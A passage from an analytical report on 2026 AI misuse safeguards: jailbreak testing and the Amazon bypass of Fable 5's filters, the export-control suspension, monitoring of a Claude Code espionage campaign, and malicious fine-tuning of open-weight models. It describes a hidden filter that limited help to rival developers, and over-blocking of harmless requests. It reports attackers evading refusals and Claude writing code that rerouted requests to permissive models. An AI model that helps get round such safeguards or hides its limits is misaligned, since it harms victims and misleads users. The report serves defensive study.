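| Private bounty run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days adapting an earlier attack, then about five days seeking a universal jailbreak | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
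| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Hours not given | Completed none of the tasks; found uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No help with harmful single requests |

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could start over whenever a filter blocked it. This attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their usual guardrails. The new filters were a large improvement, at least against this attacker.

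The bounty hours offer limited reassurance because participants could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The institute's specialists made more progress in about two days than the public did in 1,000 hours, though the public tested a close copy of the Fable 5 filters rather than the real ones. The institute warned against using its times to rank Fable 5 against other models because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing window.

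Anthropic expected the filters to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. It planned to make a serious jailbreak slow and expensive to find, then detect it and repair the filter. Anthropic therefore viewed the bypass Amazon found as an event it had predicted, though some officials considered it a failure of the safeguard.

### The order of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the bypass while testing Fable 5, and the company promptly told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.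 Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The official letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

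The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply at once only by cutting everyone off.

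According to a Reuters report by Freifeld, the letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get the models. The order went much further and also shut out citizens of allied countries. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for publicly available AI systems that people use over the internet. A June 18 letter to Lutnick, Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), questioned what the new use of these powers meant for other AI developers. The government lifted the controls before any court ruled on those doubts.

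Whatever its legal basis, the order took effect within hours because the model ran only on services that Anthropic and its partners controlled. It could not have taken effect that quickly if the model's weights had been published.

### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, described the bypass as narrow. The company had seen the technique reveal a few minor, known software flaws, and had found that other public models could identify them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new leading model.

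Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5 added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

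Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, broadly agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had got the kind of help defenders need from every AI model, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

Officials were judging Anthropic's response as well as those outputs. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also said that Amodei refused and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as an isolated case. The source said the government would not have issued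 the order if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or paused access.

The disagreement is partly about how much one successful bypass reveals about a filter. Anthropic's tests show what Amazon's researchers obtained, but they can't by themselves rule out that someone else could extend the same technique to get exploits that only a Mythos-class model can write. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is favourable evidence from a body with no stake in sales, although Anthropic is the one reporting it.

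Anthropic's own categories put exploit writing in the high-risk group, which Fable 5's filter was supposed to block. This counts against the company's description of the finding as a borderline case. The filter's failure was significant, though it did little harm because weaker models could have written the same code. The June 12 statement had mentioned only the flaws, not the exploit code.

The government's position also had weaknesses. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted guardrails no one could bypass, which many AI security experts say is impossible with any current model. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. That could be a sensible reason to delay a powerful hacking tool, but it has little to do with the Amazon finding, and repairing the filter would not have addressed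 that concern.

The two sides disagree about the release itself. Freifeld's source close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Axios' source said only that officials had known about the launch and had not objected. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause. These sources are anonymous and have an interest in the outcome, and their accounts can't all be complete.

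### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The argument would have been easier to settle if both sides had agreed beforehand on what made a jailbreak serious. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The sum of a jailbreak's scores on four axes determines which of five levels it falls into, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

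The Amazon finding is one example. The scores below come from applying the draft rules to the published facts and are not an official rating.

| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker far beyond existing tools and models | 0, because weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above 0, because it revealed more than one flaw |
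| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a real attack takes little effort or skill | Unclear; it produced exploit code in one case |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | 0 for as long as Amazon and the others who knew it kept it confidential |

Under the draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its scores on the other three axes. If further testing had shown that the bypass also revealed flaws only Fable 5 could find, its capability-gain score would have risen and the other axes would have counted. The rating therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer investigates what a jailbreak can do, and brief testing makes a zero more likely.

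The draft protects somewhat against scores that are too low. Raters can raise a jailbreak's final level above the calculated one, for instance if it has no quick fix or could combine with another unfixed weakness, but they cannot lower it. The draft still relies on people to judge capability gain, though, and the company selling the model has the most detailed evidence for that judgment.

Because jailbreaks are scored against what existing tools can do, the same jailbreak can score lower over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have scored as serious, whereas today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. The lower score is reasonable for a flaw that everyone can now repair. But when a score falls because rival models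 have become more dangerous, it doesn't mean that there is less danger.

### The replacement filter and later changes

During the suspension, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the technique in the Amazon report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier stops other jailbreaks.

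The fix, a new classifier, made Fable 5 worse for ordinary programmers because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The bypass was of low severity, but Anthropic responded by widening a safety margin that was already the largest it had used. This may have been necessary to get the model released again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how the company had addressed the government's concerns.

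On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report suspected jailbreaks and began building a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

Improvements for biology users came later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's rules to spell out harmless uses, asked a range of experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Patients could get help with lab results, students with coursework, and doctors with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so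 Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session and 85% fewer on medical and biology questions. The biology figure matches the August one and may describe the same improvement. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'* describes the cyber change as a 60% cut in false positives. That is a stronger claim, because a filter that intervenes less often may also miss more harmful requests. For biology, Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but its post doesn't include a miss rate.

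### The cost to defenders and researchers

The suspension took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Glasswing was meant to help. They were using it to find and repair flaws, which the model's withdrawal did not remove. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counts nearly 150 security leaders among its signatories and quotes Stamos's fear that American models would no longer be able to do defensive research.

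Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders should assume their adversaries already have leading models or ones almost as powerful. On that view, a restriction binds only people who follow rules. The argument is convincing for abilities that are already widespread, such as finding the flaws described in the Amazon report. It is weaker for the Firefox exploits, where Mythos 5 was ten times as successful as Opus 4.8.

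Stricter filters disrupt legitimate work less than a withdrawal does, but for longer. A security tester with a client's permission to attack its network asks for much the same help as a criminal, and Fable 5 blocks both. Anthropic directed such users to Opus 4.8 through a separate verification programme, but Opus 4.8 was much weaker, and the gap was widest on the tasks they needed it for. Anthropic later announced a programme that gives verified life scientists access to several models, including Mythos, with looser biology filters. Such programmes favour people at established institutions, who can more easily prove who they are.

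At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard meant to limit its help to rival developers building leading language models. Users could not see when it was active. Unlike an open refusal, this left AI researchers unable to tell a weak answer from a deliberately limited one. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and made the safeguard visible by using the same fallback as the other filters.

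Some business customers objected to the interventions, and one company founder told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also announced a system that would keep businesses' data in cloud storage they control while letting Anthropic look for misuse. The system was a response to the drawback of the 30-day rule, which had made monitoring easier by giving Anthropic more of its customers' data.

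### The June 2 executive order and the testing commitments

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump had taken the opposite approach by signing an order that asks developers to let the government examine powerful models before release but does not require them to. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, states that nothing in its section on releases authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new AI models.

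Under the order, government agencies develop a classified set of tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose which partners get it early. The order gave the agencies 60 days to design this arrangement. It also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

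The tests measure only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone develop a new pathogen but had modest cyber skills. The order therefore leaves out the danger that led Anthropic to block nearly all biology requests.

Before the order, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models ahead of their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such evaluations after Mythos Preview caused alarm. It also expresses doubt that the agency has the capacity to keep up.

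After the suspension, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their filters, so that officials could test the guardrails before public release. It said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its fixes for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it wanted binding rules, including one that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

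In early August, officials presented the voluntary framework to leading AI companies at the White House. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. The government decided not to publish the framework. Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, since a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about which models are covered is harder to defend, because a smaller developer can't prepare for a threshold it has never seen.

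A source familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that the framework had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The same article cites reports that the framework covers only closed models. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will treat government review as a mark of approval that these developers' models cannot get. Excluding open-weight models would also be a safety problem, because testing before release matters most for these models, which their developers cannot withdraw and repair as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

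## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code: what account monitoring caught and missed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that people were using Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write and run programs, to break into companies and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful.

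Spying falls short of catastrophic misuse, but attacking a power grid would take many of the same skills. The campaign also tested account monitoring, which caught the group after refusal training had failed to stop it.

### How the group divided the work

People chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Their software then passed tasks to several copies of Claude working in parallel. Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the copied data by its value to an intelligence service. People returned to approve the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or choosing which data to keep. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and gives timings for two stages:

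| Stage | Claude's working time | People's working time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Even with the longest human time and the shortest machine time, people accounted for only a seventh of the working time in each example. Time is a rough measure of their contribution, though, because picking a target takes minutes but matters more than hours of scanning.

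The group mostly used freely available security tools, and its own contribution was connecting them to Claude. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret discoveries, which slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They are probably less of an obstacle now, given that two OpenAI models have since broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

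### What Anthropic did, and what it was too late to stop

The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by making the work look legitimate, but they could not hide its volume. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could by hand, and the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

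By then the group had already stolen data. In one case it had also created a hidden user account in a victim's system, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning a Claude account does not close back doors in victims' networks, so warning the victims matters at least as much. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been operating before anyone noticed.

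Some outside specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. The account is also hard to check, because Anthropic named no victims, published no evidence for blaming China, and left out technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same group. It inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests but did not show the calculation.

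Anthropic has since become more open. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes internet addresses or domains for several newer operations, and Microsoft has separately described the methods used in one of them. Anthropic also found that the approach it described in 2025 had spread to criminals and lone activists. That finding makes the original account more plausible, but it comes from the same company and does not establish who ran the first campaign or how much the model did.

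### How monitoring works

A filter checks a single exchange as it happens, while monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations and accounts. The first sign may be a pace of work impossible for a human, a group of accounts that share payment details or internet addresses, or a request that a filter has blocked. Sometimes the first sign comes from outside the company, as when Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

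Human investigators then examine the conversations and try to work out which accounts belong together. If they find misuse, the company bans the accounts, uses the findings to update its filters, and may warn victims, governments and other AI developers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and as a result updated its classifiers and extended its activation probes to new warning signs. The analysis found that high-risk users differed from the rest in how well they organised the model's work, and no longer in technical skill.

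The number of bans is evidence that monitoring catches people, but it doesn't measure what share of misuse goes unnoticed. Some users are very hard to detect. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software connect to the model, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Other users reached Claude through services that keep no record of conversations, which leaves investigators little to examine.

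### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved Fable or Mythos models. In several of the most serious cases, the bans did not end the project or undo the damage:

| Who | What they used Claude for | What the ban did not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Spies whose methods match a known Russian state group | Attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | The theft of mailboxes, drone software and over 300,000 national identity records |
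| An engineering team in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude |
| A consultant probably working with Mali's intelligence service | Building a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The finished system, which runs on local models |
| Operators of a platform for virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve | Running and improving the platform; one user wanted help to alter how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | The platform itself, whose operators were back within days |

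The team in Yemen had the most destructive aims of the four, including developing a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests but not all. The team test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and used Claude again within hours to find out why.

In the virology case, a filter blocked the request about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, and the block prompted an investigation that uncovered the whole platform. But the platform's operators got new accounts and set it up to send biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operators described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

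Anthropic reports four other biology cases and does not accuse any of the scientists of intending harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt a highly lethal bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mainly clerical help. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the proposal was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two projects on toxins and venoms also went ahead largely unblocked because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from making known weapons.

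In the Mali case, Anthropic says only that the models were "local", not that they were open-weight. But running a model locally requires its weights, and for most outside groups that means downloading published ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, along with locally run models, most of them apparently Chinese. OpenAI learned this only because the user kept returning to ChatGPT to have the reports edited.

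OpenAI's most recent misuse report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda operation. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who seem not to have known who they were working for. Much of what the centre published was apparently the local hires' own honest research, so a filter that checked it for signs of danger would have found nothing.

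### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had explained such failures in general terms before any of these cases became public. Their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* argues that whether an output does harm depends largely on how and where someone uses it, and that the model usually lacks this information. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a dangerous link or file. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The danger is in the link, which the model isn't given, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model nobody can misuse is as impossible to build as a computer nobody can misuse.

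The espionage campaign fits this argument well, since only the owner's permission separates such an attack from a hired tester's work. In another case from Anthropic, which fits even better, a buyer at a Moscow design bureau had Claude write price requests and look up suppliers. Each task was mundane, but they were part of a scheme to get around European trade controls.

However, a developer has access to more information than its model does. Claude did not recognise that it was taking part in an attack on 30 organisations, but Anthropic could work this out from the accounts as a whole. A company that runs a closed model can therefore make its service safer than the model would be alone. This gives developers a larger part in preventing misuse than the phishing example suggests, though it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is about models. Their argument applies in full to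 downloaded models, because the developer has no service to monitor.

The argument is weaker where the information is dangerous in itself. Detailed instructions for making a virus spread more easily between people are a hazard even if an honest scientist asks for them, because the scientist might publish them or have an accident in the lab. A filter can recognise such a request with little context, and in the bird flu case the filters on the stronger models worked. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a few exceptions to their rule, and this should be one of them, because it covers some of the worst things anyone could do with a model.

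The orthopoxvirus and toxin projects fall in between, because the same answers could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic concludes from them that no classifier can allow all the benefits of such research while preventing the harm. It now thinks the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through trusted access, where the developer knows who is asking. Anthropic thereby concedes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's point, at least for experts.

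### Defences further downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the protection outside the model, at points that an attack has to pass through, no matter which model the attacker used. Such protections include scanning email and patching known software flaws in cybersecurity, and screening DNA orders in biology. They also work against people using open-weight models.

The cyber cases of 2026 offer some support for this. According to Anthropic, none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, all of which defenders already know how to counter. The model reduced the labour involved, so that one person could attack dozens of victims at once.

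But AI is also making the downstream defences harder to maintain. The Russian spies had AI agents test their malware against security products and rewrite it until the products couldn't detect it. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in network and security equipment, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Manufacturers can't patch flaws they don't know about, and when they do release a fix, every organisation still has to install it. Some of the criminals Anthropic tracked went from first access to full control or mass data theft within about three hours.

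DNA screening has a different gap, because it can stop only people who need to buy the DNA. The bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus already, and the orthopoxvirus application described planned work with live viruses in a high-containment laboratory. Screening is a much better defence against a novice who has no virus to start from.

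## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing downloadable models with their guardrails removed

The developer of an open-weight model has its best chance to prevent misuse before release, when it can still decide not to publish. To decide well, it needs to know what people could do with the model, which the model's refusals don't reliably show.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored zero on a test about biological weapons because it refused to answer. OpenAI also trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and that copy beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Anyone with the weights and enough money and skill could make a similar copy.

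Many people already remove refusals from published models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose labels indicated that their guardrails had been removed. The number doesn't show how capable those models are, but a developer that publishes a model's weights should expect people to remove its guardrails too.

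### The most dangerous version someone could make

Earlier open-weight releases usually came with figures on how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that the released model is the wrong version to study, because a determined attacker would alter it first. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

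The imagined attacker has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The last condition excludes attackers who could build their own model and so would gain little from downloading one.

The quantity to estimate can be written as

*C(B) = the highest score of any version θ′ that someone could make from θ for at most B*

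where *θ* is the published weights and *B* the attacker's budget. Testers can try only a few of the possible versions, so their best score is a lower bound on *C(B)*. The real maximum may be higher.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions. OpenAI then tried to make the model more skilled at biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model on specialist problems with access to a web browser, and gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind experts. For hacking, it used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text.

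The researchers compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

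| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
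| TroubleshootingBench: diagnosing failed experiments | Set by 12 specialists | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The TroubleshootingBench results fit least well with a finding of little added risk. The questions come from procedures that specialists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online, so a high score is unlikely to reflect memorised text. The unaltered gpt-oss also beat the other open-weight models on this test. But OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune those other models, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them and make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

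Before this, OpenAI had tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology by roughly halving the text it took from several biology sources, but it found no clear benefit. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had no such cut.

The hacking results were weaker. Training improved the model's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and o3 beat every version. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training helped little because the model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals gained nothing, and because the browser rarely helped. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

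An attacker can also have the model retry a puzzle it fails. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws may be able to make that many attempts on their own computers, but an intruder who did so in a live network would probably be detected.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why the company released the models. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, because at least one existing model came close on most tests.

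### What the outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It worked from an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on o4-mini. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent. One recommendation concerned ProtocolQA, which had become unusually important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance and retested all the models.

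METR considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed, which was to publish clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below High. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove one reference to an unpublished draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

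### How quickly the scores aged

OpenAI's results describe the summer of 2025. By July 2026, several open-weight models were well ahead of gpt-oss-120b on general tests, as a comparison with Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) makes clear:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | Best open-weight model in Inkling's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1% | 87.2% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) |
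| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (very hard academic questions) | 14.9% | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 62.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

The developers ran their own tests, so small differences in scores mean little, and none of the tests measures dangerous ability directly. But gpt-oss fell short in the simulated networks because it lacked general skill. In 2025 every model scored zero there without hints, but the best closed models can now break into simulated company networks unaided. The gpt-oss results therefore don't show what malicious fine-tuning would do to an open-weight model released today. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might one day reach the High threshold.

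### Inkling, a year later

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling on July 15, 2026. The company was focusing on models that customers can adapt, rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling is much larger than gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory across several chips, so fewer people can run it on their own equipment.

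After the release, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* described how the company had assessed Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Its staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. They also tested a broad range of other misuse, and tried pairs of harmful and harmless requests as text, images and sound in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

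Four outside organisations then had early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage work. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models. It also reports that those who examined the safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. Only FAR.AI's work dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse.

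Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its tests of weapons and hacking ability on them. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what those existing models already posed.

This assessment covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's did, and its outside testers examined the model itself, whereas METR reviewed only a method. But it is a weaker test of the worst case, because Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but no training to make the model better at biology or hacking. In the gpt-oss tests, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, so a test that only removes refusals could capture a good part of the danger but miss the rest.

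Readers can also check less of Thinking Machines' testing. Wallace and colleagues named their comparison models and published scores with margins of error, while Thinking Machines gives only its conclusions about dangerous abilities. The safety scores in Inkling's model card measure how well the released model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. On FORTRESS, a set of adversarial requests where a higher score is better, Inkling scored 78%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 36% and Claude Fable 5 96%. These scores may help a business choose a model for its customers, but they no longer apply once an attacker has trained the refusals away. The company also advises running Inkling with separate filters, but an attacker can ignore that advice.

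Still, Thinking Machines published more than most developers do. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests carried out before release. Most of their evidence dates from 2025, and Inkling is at least a partial second example. Other developers may run such tests privately, but customers and governments can't judge unpublished results.

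### The marginal-risk argument

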